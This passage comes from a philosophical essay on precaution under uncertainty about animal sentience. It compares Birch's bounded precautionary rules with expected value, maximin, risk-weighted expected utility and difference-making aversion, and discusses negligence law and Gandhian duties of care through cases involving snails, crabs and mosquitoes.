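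Birch's rules therefore don't compare risks and costs by expected value, so the dilemma again depends on step 5. A critic will say that the farmers in Case 1 accept a cost of 8 to prevent 5 units of expected suffering, while the government in Case 2 refuses to accept a cost of 8 to prevent 1,000 units. A defender of the rules needs a theory that explains why these choices aren't mistakes.

Giving agony extra weight doesn't explain the disagreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers think expected utility already has precaution "built in" because very bad outcomes get very low utilities. Here, the figure of 100 already includes everything bad about the snails' suffering. If it should have been 200, the expected value of the present method would be −10, and the two approaches would agree.

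### Worst-case reasoning

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −100 under the present method and −8 under the gentler one, so maximin selects the gentler method. It would still do so if the probability of sentience were one in a trillion, or if the gentler method's worst case were −99.

Hardly anyone would use maximin for every decision. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

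The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore restricts maximin to decisions that meet four conditions:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

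Gardiner thinks these conditions explain why people buy insurance. They also fit bounded precaution well, since the condition about realistic outcomes works like an evidence bar, which excludes the microbes, and the condition about gains works like a proportionality test. If the present method only makes snails slightly cheaper, people may care little about losing it, but if it also yields a life-saving drug, they will care a lot and maximin won't apply. A defender could use these conditions to justify Birch's verdicts in both cases.

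The difficulty is the condition about likelihoods. If the estimate of 5% is solid, Case 1 doesn't meet this condition, so Gardiner's rule gives no reason to override expected value. If the estimate is extremely insecure, the rule may apply, but then the figure of −5 is insecure too. Restricted in this way, maximin mostly applies where expected value gives no firm answer.

Oddly, this means that animals can lose protection without any new evidence that they can't suffer. Suppose a government protects the snails while nobody can reliably estimate their probability of sentience, and then excellent research establishes that it is 5%. Gardiner's rule no longer applies and expected value is against protection, so the snails lose it. A defender of the rule can accept this, because the protection was a response to ignorance, which the research has reduced. The defender can also say that estimates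 for most invertebrates are insecure, so the gap between bounded precaution and expected value is large.

A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to forgone benefits. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best one people could have had if they had known the truth. Choosing the gentler method leads to a regret of 8 if the snails can't suffer, and keeping the present method leads to a regret of 92 if they can. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again the gentler method. But minimax regret would reject that method if using it meant losing more than 50, whereas maximin would accept losses of up to 100. Like maximin, it ignores the probability of sentience.

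### Values that people won't trade

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred explains why someone might care so little about gains by arguing that some values are incommensurable, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. Someone might think, for example, that no amount of money saved on snails could make up for agony. In that case, 8 and 100 don't belong on the same scale, and comparing −5 with −8 was a mistake.

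This view rejects step 5 outright, but it is hard to stop it from going too far. If no saving can justify agony, it is natural to think that no saving can justify even a very small chance of agony, and then the hospital loses its power cable again. An evidence bar can screen out the smallest chances, but then a slight difference in evidence near the bar can determine whether a chance of agony is ignored or outweighs any amount of money.

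Money can also pay for things that do matter. If farmers lose enough income, some of them may go without medicine, and then we are comparing one kind of suffering with another. A defender can reply that we can often recognise a trivial benefit. For example, nobody would let a factory poison a worker to make its toys a penny cheaper. That seems right, but the poisoning is certain to hurt someone, while there is only a 5% chance that the snails can suffer.

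### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a rule that is cautious but still takes account of probabilities. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) describes a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus some chances of doing better. The snails' present treatment guarantees at least −100 and has a 95% chance of turning out 100 better. Expected-value reasoning gives this improvement a weight of 0.95. Someone who cares more about bad outcomes may give it less weight.

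A function *r* converts each probability into the weight that the person gives it. If *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on are the values of the outcomes from worst to best, and *P*ᵢ is the probability of getting at least *x*ᵢ, the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

REU = *x*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*x*₃ − *x*₂) + …

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A common cautious choice is *r*(*p*) = *p*². The value of the present method is then

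−100 + 0.95² × 100 = −100 + 90.25 = −9.75.

The gentler method has a certain cost, so its value is still −8, and the rule favours it.

Squaring the probability is like running the gamble twice and counting only the worse result. If the snails have a 5% chance of being sentient, the chance of a bad result in at least one of two independent runs is 9.75%, so this form of caution nearly doubles the weight of an improbable harm. At a cost of 8, it lowers the probability at which protection becomes worthwhile from 8% to about 4.1%.

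Buchak argues that there is no uniquely rational way to weigh these chances, so a cautious person isn't miscalculating. She compares three programmes that increase expected value equally. One reduces the chance of a disaster, as insurance does, one brings a small, nearly certain benefit, and one increases the chance of something wonderful. Someone who avoids risk prefers them in that order, while someone who maximises expected value is indifferent.

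The gentler farming method is like insurance because it helps only if the snails can suffer. Covering a planet with servers in the hope of creating blissful minds is more like buying a lottery ticket. If we square the probability, a 1% chance of a hundred trillion happy minds counts as ten billion minds, rather than the trillion that expected value gives. So this theory can explain why people might make sacrifices for possibly suffering snails but not for possibly blissful software.

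### Plans that don't last

Risk-weighted expected utility can lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose the gentler method costs 15, and a study of the snails is about to be published. It has a 50% chance of showing that they aren't sentient and a 50% chance of raising the probability of sentience to 10%, so the probability before the study is still 5%.

The government considers two plans. Under the first, it requires the gentler method unless the study shows that the snails aren't sentient. It then has an even chance of paying 15 or nothing, so the plan's risk-weighted value is −15 + 0.5² × 15 = −11.25. Under the second, it keeps the present method whatever the study shows, and the plan's value is −9.75. The second value is higher, so the government plans to keep the present method.

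Now suppose the study raises the probability to 10%. The value of the present method falls to −100 + 0.9² × 100 = −19, so the government pays 15 for the gentler one. It abandons its plan even though it knew the study might have this result. If it had foreseen its change of mind, it would have paid up to 1.5 units to stop the study, which is strange for a cautious government. If it maximised expected value, it would keep the present method both before and after the study.

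A defender can reply that governments can bind themselves. If lawmakers decide in advance which results will lead to protection, later officials can't change the plan merely because the risk looks different to them. BAR works a little like this, since it fixes the standard of evidence before anyone knows which animals will meet it. But the officials must then stick to the plan even when reapplying the risk-weighted rule would favour breaking it.

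Like the threshold rule for prawn farms, risk-weighted expected utility can give different verdicts depending on whether we consider decisions separately or together. Suppose a hundred groups of animals are in the same position as the snails in Case 1, and whether one group is sentient has no bearing on how likely the others are to be. If we consider each group separately, we should protect it, since leaving it unprotected has a risk-weighted value of −9.75 and protecting it has a value of −8. But if we consider the groups together, we should protect none of them. Protecting all hundred has a value of −800, while leaving them all unprotected has a risk-weighted value of only about −620, because the worst result is extremely unlikely to happen for every group at once.

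The natural answer is that people should consider all their decisions together, but this makes the rule less distinctive, because considering many unrelated risks together brings its verdicts closer to those of expected value. Buchak considers the wider situation, and notes that if the world is already uncertain enough, in a technical sense, someone who avoids risk can have reason to choose the charity with the higher expected value.

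For sentience, though, the risks are often correlated, especially if, as Clatterbuck suggests is possible, sentience is hard to evolve and related species tend to share it. If the hundred groups were certain to be alike in sentience, leaving them unprotected would have a value of −975, and the rule would favour protecting them all. Risk aversion therefore matters more when the uncertainty comes from one big question about consciousness than from many small ones.

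### When the probability is a guess

So far the probability in Case 1 has been exactly 5%. Scientists might say only that it is between 1% and 9%. The expected value of the present method is then between −1 and −9, and the gentler method still costs 8.

One rule for such cases, which philosophers call α-maximin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values, with a weight of α on the best and 1 − α on the worst. If α is 0, the present method is worth −9 and the government should switch. If α is 0.25, the present method is worth 0.25 × −1 + 0.75 × −9 = −7, and the government should keep it. The verdict changes when α is one-eighth, so here only a government that strongly dislikes uncertain probabilities departs from the verdict at 5%.

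The result also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If adding a more pessimistic expert raises the top of the range from 9% to 15%, the value at α = 0.25 falls from −7 to −11.5, and the government should switch. A critic will say this gives the most extreme expert too much influence. A defender can reply that a single figure of 5% would hide a real disagreement, and that the government can require good evidence before it counts an expert's view. Choosing a single figure also requires deciding how much influence each expert should have.

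Dislike of uncertain probabilities doesn't always favour animals. Clatterbuck thinks it favours either helping creatures whose sentience is well established, such as people, or doing more research. We have much better evidence about what a donation does for children than about what it does for shrimp. Whether the dislike favours animals depends on which option people see as uncertain. A regulator may see the uncertainty in the present method, which the gentler method would replace, while a donor may see it in the gift.

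Expected value can favour research too. Suppose a study could settle whether the snails are sentient before anyone decides how to farm them. The government would then pay 8 only in the 5% of cases in which they are, for an expected cost of 0.4. Without the study, its best option has an expected value of −5, so the study is worth up to 4.6. Birch's amended rules also allow urgent research when the evidence is thin, so the two approaches may recommend the same first step. (If farming continues during the study, any suffering in the meantime reduces the study's value.)

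### Aversion to acting for nothing

People can also be cautious about wasting their efforts. Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that she thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. Her decision maximises expected value because there are so many insects, but one could reasonably call it a huge risk because she is 99% sure that the money will achieve nothing.

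To represent this kind of caution, we apply *r* to the difference that an action makes. In Case 1, switching to the gentler method makes things 92 better if the snails are sentient and 8 worse if they aren't. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² again, the value of switching is

−8 + 0.05² × 100 = −7.75.

Not switching makes no difference, so its value is 0, and the rule rejects the precaution. The rule would favour a precaution costing 8 only if the probability of sentience exceeded about 28%. When we applied the same function to the state of the world, the threshold was about 4.1%.

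Here are the verdicts on the precaution in both cases:

| Rule | Snails (Case 1) | Microbes (Case 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Reject: −5 without it, −8 with it | Accept: −1,000 without it, −8 with it |
| Maximin | Accept: −100 without it, −8 with it | Accept: −1 billion without it, −8 with it |
| Risk-weighted, state of the world | Accept: −9.75 without it, −8 with it | Accept: about −2,000 without it, −8 with it |
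| Risk-weighted, difference made | Reject: 0 without it, −7.75 with it | Reject: 0 without it, about −8 with it |
| Birch's 2017 rules | Accept | Reject |

Neither form of risk aversion supports both of the verdicts that follow from Birch's rules. Someone averse to bad states of the world gives a possible harm at least as much weight as its probability, and so accepts every precaution that expected value favours, including the one for microbes. Someone averse to acting for nothing rejects every precaution that expected value rejects, including the one for snails. A defender of Birch's rules needs a further condition, such as Gardiner's, that threats must be realistic.

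Figures from Clatterbuck illustrate how the type of caution can change which programme ranks first. One programme would help 100 million farmed shrimp with a 10% chance of being sentient, and another would help 1,000 people. The expected benefit is 100,000 for the shrimp programme and 40,000 for the human one. Aversion to bad states of the world increases the shrimp programme's lead from 60,000 to 150,000. Aversion to acting for nothing cuts the shrimp programme's value to 10,000 but leaves the human programme's at 40,000, so the human programme ranks first.

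### Which risk aversion does Birch mean?

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, concludes that "erring on the side of caution" would require many changes to what people now do. In the 2026 commentary, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion and between their implications for policy. This is a fair request, because in the snail case two officials could want to err on the side of caution, use the same probabilities and the same function *r*, and still disagree about whether to change the farming method.

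The commentary's title also raises the question of whose attitudes should count. In Case 1 the farmers pay for the gentler method, while the snails bear the risk if nobody adopts it. A snail that can suffer gains nothing when officials avoid wasted effort. If precaution is for the sake of the animals, aversion to bad states of the world seems the better interpretation, though a farmer who has to pay may disagree.

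*Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2021) raises a similar question about research on laboratory models of the human brain, such as clusters of living neurons. Żuradzki points out that banning this research gives up its social benefits whether or not the models have a high moral status. People who favour a ban think that wrongly denying the models this status is much worse than wrongly granting it. Żuradzki asks them to explain why even a very slight chance of wrongly denying it is enough to justify a ban. Gardiner's conditions don't explain this if the research might cure serious diseases, because people care a great deal about that gain.

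One way to avoid choosing between types of caution is to look for policies that all of them favour. Rethink Priorities' *Risk aversion in wild animal welfare* treats agreement between them as a further reason to choose a policy, and suggests that they are more likely to agree on measures that reduce suffering without changing the number or mix of animals. The gentler farming method seems to be such a measure. If the probability that snails are sentient were 30%, even someone averse to acting for nothing would accept it, because −8 + 0.3² × 100 = 1, but at 5% the disagreement remains.

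### Is it reasonable to mind acting for nothing?

This attitude can lead people to make the world worse. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example with a coin toss. In this version of it, the numbers show how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Depending on a fair coin toss, option A gives the world a value of 20 or 10, and option B gives it a value of 21 or 10. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B. But A is certain to make things 10 better than doing nothing, whereas B makes no difference if the coin lands heads. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the difference A makes is worth 10 and the difference B makes is worth 5.25, so someone averse to making no difference chooses A.

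Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference can't come from pure benevolence, though they don't call it immoral. They also show that it can defeat a group's shared aims. For example, two donors might each choose between saving two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, and taking a gamble that saves four lives if it succeeds. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. The donors save four lives in total whether they both gamble or both play safe, but playing safe also causes the harm twice.

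Clatterbuck replies that the attitude need not be self-centred. Someone might care about how many possible futures an action improves, and give up some chance of a wonderful future to make an improvement more likely. An outsider could also object to Jane's decision about the insects without wanting to be the one who does good. These points make the attitude easier to understand, but it is still a reason to choose A over B.

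Another problem is that the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. According to *Better difference-making views*, the standard form of this attitude gives special weight to a default option and can favour the status quo, though modified forms can avoid this.

Suppose the law already requires the gentler method for snails, and a minister proposes to repeal it. Repeal makes things 8 better if the snails aren't sentient and 92 worse if they are, so its value is −92 + 0.95² × 100 = −1.75, and the minister should keep the law. Yet the same attitude to risk counts against introducing the law in the first place, so the snails' protection depends on whether an earlier government had already passed it.

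### The jump at the evidence bar

In Case 2, the evidence bar keeps the government from relying on a probability that nobody can check. Expected value favours the measure for microbes as long as their probability of sentience is above eight in a billion. It is hard to imagine evidence that could tell us whether that probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but the decision depends on it. Clatterbuck notes that if we assign even a tiny probability to the view that all matter is conscious, we could end up spending our resources on the welfare of rocks because there are so many of them. An evidence bar prevents this because nobody has good evidence that rocks can suffer.

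Under bounded precaution, a small change in evidence can cause a sudden jump in protection. Suppose two orders of animals face the same possible suffering, but one has two credible indicators of sentience and the other has none because an experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the two may be almost equally strong, but only the first gets legal protection. Repeating the experiment with a few more animals could then give the second order full protection.

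Legal limits often produce jumps like this, and we accept them because a clear limit is easier to follow and harder to argue about. Birch's proposal for urgent research also adds a step between no protection and full protection. But a jump matters more when it affects a large industry or billions of animals.

A defender could make protection increase more gradually with the evidence. Carranza Pinedo (2026) discusses how precaution relates to uncertainty in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*. Expected value is the most obvious gradual rule, since the amount worth spending is *p* × *H*. Risk-weighted expected utility is also gradual, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the amount worth spending is about twice that when *p* is small. So removing the jump doesn't by itself turn precaution into expected value, though it does require probability estimates, which the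 bar allowed people to avoid.

### Shriver's division of labour

The philosopher Adam Shriver would use each approach for different decisions. In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience* (2020), he imagines a fire at an agricultural research facility where firefighters have time to save only one group: ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants.

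Suppose all four kinds of animal meet the evidence bar. If the firefighters then treated every animal equally, they would save the ants, since there are more of them. Shriver finds this implausible because the evidence that the other animals are sentient is so much stronger. Birch's rules don't imply that the firefighters should save the ants, because they were never meant for choices between animals, but they also don't settle which animals to save.

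The firefighters can use probabilities to choose. Shriver supposes that the chance of sentience is 95% for cows, 80% for chickens, 60% for fish and 10% for ants. The expected number of sentient animals saved is then 9.5 cows, 12 chickens, 30 fish or 7 ants, so the firefighters should save the fish if every sentient life counts equally. Shriver admits that such probabilities are rough, and worries that people who use them may adjust their estimates whenever an expert makes a claim, without examining the argument for it.

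Shriver recommends precaution for basic legal protections, and for decisions where wrongly denying sentience could do great harm and wrongly attributing it could do relatively little. When the possible harms are more evenly matched, people should estimate probabilities, though rights and autonomy may matter too.

This is a sensible way to organise the work, and it spares lawmakers from having to give a probability every time they consider a basic protection. But precaution and expected value usually agree when protection is very cheap, as they do about chickens, so the choice between them doesn't matter in many of the cases that Shriver assigns to precaution.

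The snails are a harder test. A cost of 8 looks small relative to suffering with a badness of 100, which favours precaution. But there is a 95% chance that the farmers would bear that cost for no benefit. If that chance affects whether the cost counts as small, people need to know the probability to decide whether they may ignore it.

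## Can a duty not to be reckless give precaution its own force?

A demolition crew that blows up a building without checking whether anyone is inside has acted recklessly, even if the building turns out to be empty. Some defenders of precaution apply the same reasoning to crabs. They take precaution to be about what people owe to beings they might harm, so they think it is a mistake to treat it as a rival to expected value or maximin, which rank options by their outcomes.

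This would answer step 6 of the dilemma, which is only about decision rules. But the crew also needs to know how long to search before going ahead, and a duty that doesn't specify this is not much help.

### Gratuitous suffering

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch starts from the claim, which he thinks all reasonable people accept, that we shouldn't make sentient beings suffer without a good reason. He calls such suffering "gratuitous". Under his Framework Principle 1, people should at minimum avoid causing it intentionally or through recklessness or negligence.

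Suffering can be gratuitous in two ways. Sometimes the activity that causes it is indefensible, like torturing an animal for fun, and the only proportionate response is to stop. In other cases the activity, such as farming or medical research, is defensible on at least one reasonable view, but people do it without taking proportionate precautions. Boiling crabs for food presumably falls into the second category.

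Earlier attempts to state this consensus often required people to reduce harm as far as "reasonably possible". Birch thinks this demands too much, because it is always reasonably possible to stop the harmful activity. We could all give up driving to spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that we must. He therefore asks only for proportionate steps, which do enough about the risk given the reasons for the activity and the evidence about how severe and prolonged the suffering might be.

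Principle 1 can conflict with simply adding up welfare. Suppose a showman boils a bird alive in front of a thousand people, each of whom gets 1 unit of pleasure from it, and the bird's suffering has a badness of 100. The pleasure outweighs the suffering by 1,000 to 100, but Principle 1 forbids the show because enjoying cruelty isn't a good reason for causing suffering. Someone who maximises expected value could also reject the show by giving cruel pleasures no value. Either way, someone has to decide which reasons count before adding anything up.

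Birch wants people with very different ethical views to accept Principle 1. A Kantian might see it as a duty to oneself, while a utilitarian would use the principle of utility to decide what counts as enough. So the principle is compatible with expected value but doesn't depend on it. It doesn't depend on other precautionary principles either, so someone who rejects precaution about climate change or public health could still accept it.

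### Considering precautions and taking them

Framework Principle 2 applies this duty to beings whose sentience is in doubt. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. A cook can't escape the duty by saying he doesn't believe crabs feel pain. He is negligent if he hasn't looked at the evidence, and reckless if he knows the evidence and still refuses to take proportionate steps.

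There are two duties here, one to consider precautions and one to take those that are proportionate. A crab processor who never asks whether crabs might suffer fails in the first duty. A second processor might study the evidence and conclude that stunning is proportionate, but boil the crabs unstunned to save money. She fails only in the second duty. A third might study the evidence just as carefully but wrongly conclude that stunning would be disproportionate. He has complied with Principle 2, but if his crabs suffer, their suffering is still gratuitous under Principle 1.

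Birch's example of dust mites shows that the duty to consider may change our behaviour very little. We would have to think about what we do to them, but we might then justifiably go on washing our sheets as before.

The duty to consider still has some force, because people affect many animals without thinking about them. It can also require something different from maximising expected value. Suppose an inquiry into dust mites would cost 1 unit and have a 2% chance of finding a measure with a net benefit of 20. Its expected benefit is 0.4, so someone who maximises expected value wouldn't hold it, but the duty would still require at least some thought about the mites. If a moment's thought is enough, the duty requires very little, and if a full inquiry is needed, we have to know when an inquiry costs too much to be worth holding.

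The duty to take precautions is stronger, but its content comes entirely from the word "proportionate". Birch admits that his principles are "very thin", and leaves disagreements about proportionality to a democratic procedure. The legal scholar John Adenitire warns in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* that seeking consensus among such different views may lead to a minimal standard of protection. Birch's reply to this kind of criticism is that a more demanding principle would lose the consensus he needs. The need for consensus is a good reason for a government to start with Birch's principles, but it doesn't give the third processor a reason to change his mind about stunning.

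### A cautious character

One could also ask what sort of person one should be, instead of trying to derive particular actions from the duty. Knutsson and Munthe take this approach in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* (2017) because they think specific precautions are often very hard to justify. We may not know how intensely an animal can suffer, how to count very large numbers of small animals, or what our actions will do to wild populations. Sparing insects that eat crops, for example, could lead to more insect suffering overall.

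They particularly emphasise what Munthe calls "the price of precaution". To justify a precaution, we have to show both that it reduces a risk and that it is better than the other precautions we could have taken with the same time and money. This is easy when a decision is already mostly fixed. A teacher who is going to dissect insects in class anyway can anaesthetise them first with a few minutes of cold or carbon dioxide. It is much harder to justify replacing a lawn with gravel to reduce the number of insects that live and suffer there, because we could spend the money on so many other things.

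Knutsson and Munthe's argument about character avoids these difficulties. If there are good scientific reasons to think that certain animals can suffer, a decent person will be disposed to notice those animals and consider their possible interests. There are such reasons for fish and some invertebrates, and people often affect these animals, so a decent person will sometimes have their interests in mind. Knutsson and Munthe say that the risk to insects would affect how this person thinks about a walk in the forest, but they don't say whether the person would avoid the walk for fear of stepping on them.

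This virtue is more than a duty to complete paperwork before boiling crabs, because it requires people to see the animals differently. It is also clearly not a decision rule, so step 6 doesn't apply to it. But Knutsson and Munthe, who present their view as a complement to theories about actions, recognise that its less specific guidance is a serious drawback. Two equally attentive ministers could disagree about whether to make stunning compulsory, and the virtue wouldn't settle which was right.

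A duty not to be reckless may not be independent of weighing either. Knutsson and Munthe mention an old idea, associated with Aristotle, that caution lies between rashness and over-caution. To know whether a minister who bans crab fishing is cautious or over-cautious, we need a view of how much protection the evidence justifies.

### The Hand formula

The best-known legal formula for deciding who has been careless is a problem for anyone who wants recklessness and negligence to replace the weighing of costs and benefits. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

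On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when six of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the man who looked after it had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. A court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

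Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that a barge will break away, the seriousness *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precautions makes the owner liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Stunning crabs has the higher expected value under exactly this condition. In the snail case, the gentler farming method costs 8 and would prevent an expected 5 units of suffering, so farmers who keep the present method aren't negligent. If this is what negligence means, the duty to avoid it adds nothing to a comparison of expected values.

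Birch doesn't use Hand's formula, but in his account, whether a step is proportionate depends on similar factors: the reasons for an activity, the evidence of suffering, and how bad the suffering would be. So he needs a way to combine them that doesn't just restate Hand's formula in words.

### Negligence without the formula

Many legal scholars think that the formula misdescribes negligence. Even in the barge case, Hand didn't put numbers into it. The court held only that it was "a fair requirement" to have a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, which custom might settle.

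Wright (2003) says in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that Hand mentioned this kind of test in only eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge, and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Wright argues that courts usually apply standards of justice instead, which depend on who puts whom at risk and for whose benefit. Most people think it is unjust to expose others to a substantial risk they haven't accepted merely for one's own gain, even if the gain is greater than the expected loss. But they don't think anyone must accept a heavy burden to rescue a stranger from a danger that someone else created, even if the rescue would do more good than harm.

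This matters for the snails, since they bear the risk while the farmers save the money. In Wright's reading, the American Law Institute's influential 1934 summary of negligence law excused the risks of socially valuable activities only under several conditions, including that the benefits *significantly* outweigh the risks. Suppose this means the benefits must be at least twice as large. Keeping the present method saves 8 and creates an expected 5 units of suffering. Since 8 is less than twice 5, the farmers would have to switch, although expected value alone wouldn't require it.

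So a duty not to be negligent can involve weighing without giving the same verdicts as expected value. It also has a rationale, because a farmer who imposes a risk on another being for profit has more to justify than someone who takes a risk with their own life. A critic will reply that there is a 95% chance that the snails can't feel anything, and so a 95% chance that the farmers aren't wronging anyone. But the same is true of a demolition crew that thinks a building is 95% likely to be empty, and we would still expect the crew to look inside. (Looking inside is cheap and settles the question, whereas nobody has a comparable test for snails.)

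The legal scholar Emad Atiq keeps Hand's formula but changes how it applies to groups. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recommends comparing the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person before comparing the totals. Atiq bases this on impartiality, the idea that we shouldn't treat other people's interests as less important than our own. In the 1970s, for example, Ford argued that a safety feature for its Pinto would have cost $137 million in total and prevented only $49.5 million of harm. The jury still found Ford negligent. Atiq thinks the verdict makes sense because the feature cost $11 per car, while the people it would have protected risked burning to death.

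Atiq writes about people, but we can apply the method to animals. Suppose stunning a crab costs 8 and spares it an expected suffering of 5, and four diners split the cost equally. The total cost is greater than the suffering spared, which counts against stunning. But each diner would pay only 2 to spare the crab 5, so comparing individuals favours stunning.

The same method can favour people over insects. Suppose a farmer will lose 1,000 units if pests eat the crop, and spraying would cause an expected 0.001 units of suffering to each of a billion insects. The farmer stands to lose far more than any single insect, so comparing individuals favours spraying, even though the insects' expected suffering adds up to a million units. This comparison would also count against razing London for the sake of its insects, since each resident would lose far more than any insect could expect to gain.

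*Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, a Jotwell review of Atiq's article, points out that one precaution may cost each customer only a few cents, but hundreds of such precautions could make a product unaffordable. The same problem applies to animals. If we require small precautions for crabs, then snails, then every insect that might be sentient, poor families could pay much more for food. Atiq accepts that the method probably needs further limits to deal with this problem.

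### Malaria nets and mosquitoes

Birch has since looked for a way to justify some harm to insects without adding up harms and benefits. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch 2026) considers insecticide-coated nets, which protect people from malaria by killing mosquitoes. The deaths can be slow, and one recent treatment cramps the insects' wing muscles, so they can't fly and they starve. If every mosquito has a robust right not to be harmed, meaning one that human interests can't easily override, it is hard to see how we could justify using these nets, but more children would die without them.

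Birch's solution comes from Mahatma Gandhi. In 1926 a mill owner in Ahmedabad asked Gandhi what to do about 60 stray dogs living in the mill, some of which had rabies. Nobody could reliably tell which dogs were safe, and Gandhi replied that the owner could kill them all. Gandhi called the view behind this answer "progressive ahimsaism", after *ahimsa*, the Indian ideal of nonviolence. On this view, we may harm other beings to sustain ourselves or to protect those in our care, but only if the harm is unavoidable and as small as possible, and only after we have thought the matter through and tried every alternative. Birch limits the view to beings that are plausibly sentient.

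Gandhi's "duties of care" are duties to look after particular people or animals, such as one's own children. In negligence law, the term means a duty towards people one might injure. A parent who hangs up a net doesn't have to balance the child against the mosquitoes, and Birch notes that "numbers have no role". For Gandhi, no number of mosquitoes would make it wrong to protect the child, whereas the number matters in an expected-value calculation. On Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's assumptions about insects, ten million mosquitoes count for as much as one person in expectation.

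People could use duties of care to excuse anything. An abattoir owner, for example, could say that he must kill animals to look after his employees. Birch answers that a duty of care is binding only if it comes from a social role that someone sincerely committed to nonviolence could take on. Such a person could run a mill but not an abattoir. Birch expects disagreement about other roles, and doesn't think any algorithm could resolve it.

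Angie Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, objects that the view gives duties of care far too much power, since it seems to let a parent kill a million children to save one of their own. Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, replies that Gandhi's commitment to nonviolence rules this out, because there are nearly always peaceful ways to resolve a conflict between people. This is probably true, but it makes the wrongness of killing the children depend on there being an alternative, so Pepper's objection still applies in the rare case where there isn't one.

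Pepper would give insects robust rights and, when these conflict with human rights, compare the interests at stake. Protecting a child from malaria may justify killing mosquitoes, but disliking their buzzing doesn't. On this view, even justified killing wrongs the mosquitoes, so we have a continuing duty to look for other ways to prevent malaria. The approach openly involves weighing interests, but this duty gives precaution some force after the weighing is over. Someone who maximises expected value would keep looking for alternatives only if searching had a higher expected value than stopping.

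Birch doubts that insects can have robust rights in this sense. A single mosquito poses very little risk to anyone, and only the whole population is a serious threat. He argues that if we may kill each mosquito because of the threat they pose together, we are no longer treating them as individuals with rights.

### Can we know what is necessary without weighing?

In *Ethics for a tragic world*, Gary O'Brien (2026) raises a more practical problem with the example of a farmer who uses insecticide to feed her family. Gandhi's view permits this, and it may permit her to feed her village too. But if she sells food to thousands of strangers, it is hard to say that they are all in her care. The same is true of an aid worker who distributes malaria nets. Yet large organisations are often best placed to reduce harm, for example by developing indoor farms that keep insects out without poisoning them.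 O'Brien suggests treating humanity as a collective agent with a duty to care for all sentient beings.

Birch largely accepts the criticism, and admits it is a stretch to say that all of humanity is under one person's care. But if we stretch the duty that far, as O'Brien's proposal would, mosquitoes and children are both in our care. We then can't use the duty to decide which to protect, and have to compare their interests after all.

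The word "unavoidable" raises a similar difficulty. The anthrozoologist Samantha Hurn and the philosopher Alexander Badman-King study a religious community in Wales that practises ahimsa. In *The ‘insect challenge’* (2026), they worry that, outside its religious setting, Gandhi's view starts to look like a way of justifying harm when we should be trying to reduce it. Birch replies that nobody can avoid justifying harm. When people promise to reduce it "as far as possible", they mean as far as their other commitments allow. They don't mean that they will starve themselves to death, although that is possible, so they already think that some reasons outweigh the duty not to harm.

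This seems right, and it means that necessity can't replace weighing. Treating a dog for fleas, one of Birch's own examples, may kill hundreds of insects. If the fleas are making the dog seriously ill, the treatment looks necessary. But if they only make it scratch occasionally, we have to decide how much itching it should put up with for the sake of the fleas. Pepper would first ask whether we need to keep dogs as pets at all.

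But people can make such judgements without calculating expected values. Gandhi worried about drinking milk, and between 1926 and 1935 he tried replacing it with coconut, almond paste, peanut paste and soya beans. He became ill each time and ended the experiment. He could have kept avoiding milk and stayed ill, so milk was unavoidable only in the sense that he thought his health mattered more. He made that judgement without working out how much animal suffering his health was worth.

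## Is precaution a procedure rather than a decision rule?

Gandhi could decide for himself how much his health mattered, but a government that decides whether processors must stun crabs is deciding for millions of people, who disagree about how much animals matter. Some philosophers therefore think precaution should guide how a government chooses, without determining which option it chooses.

If precaution is a procedure, the dilemma might not apply to it, because the dilemma is about rules that permit or forbid options. But a procedure still has to end in a choice, and the people who make that choice will have to compare the risk to the crabs with the burden on everyone else.

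### A rule about rules

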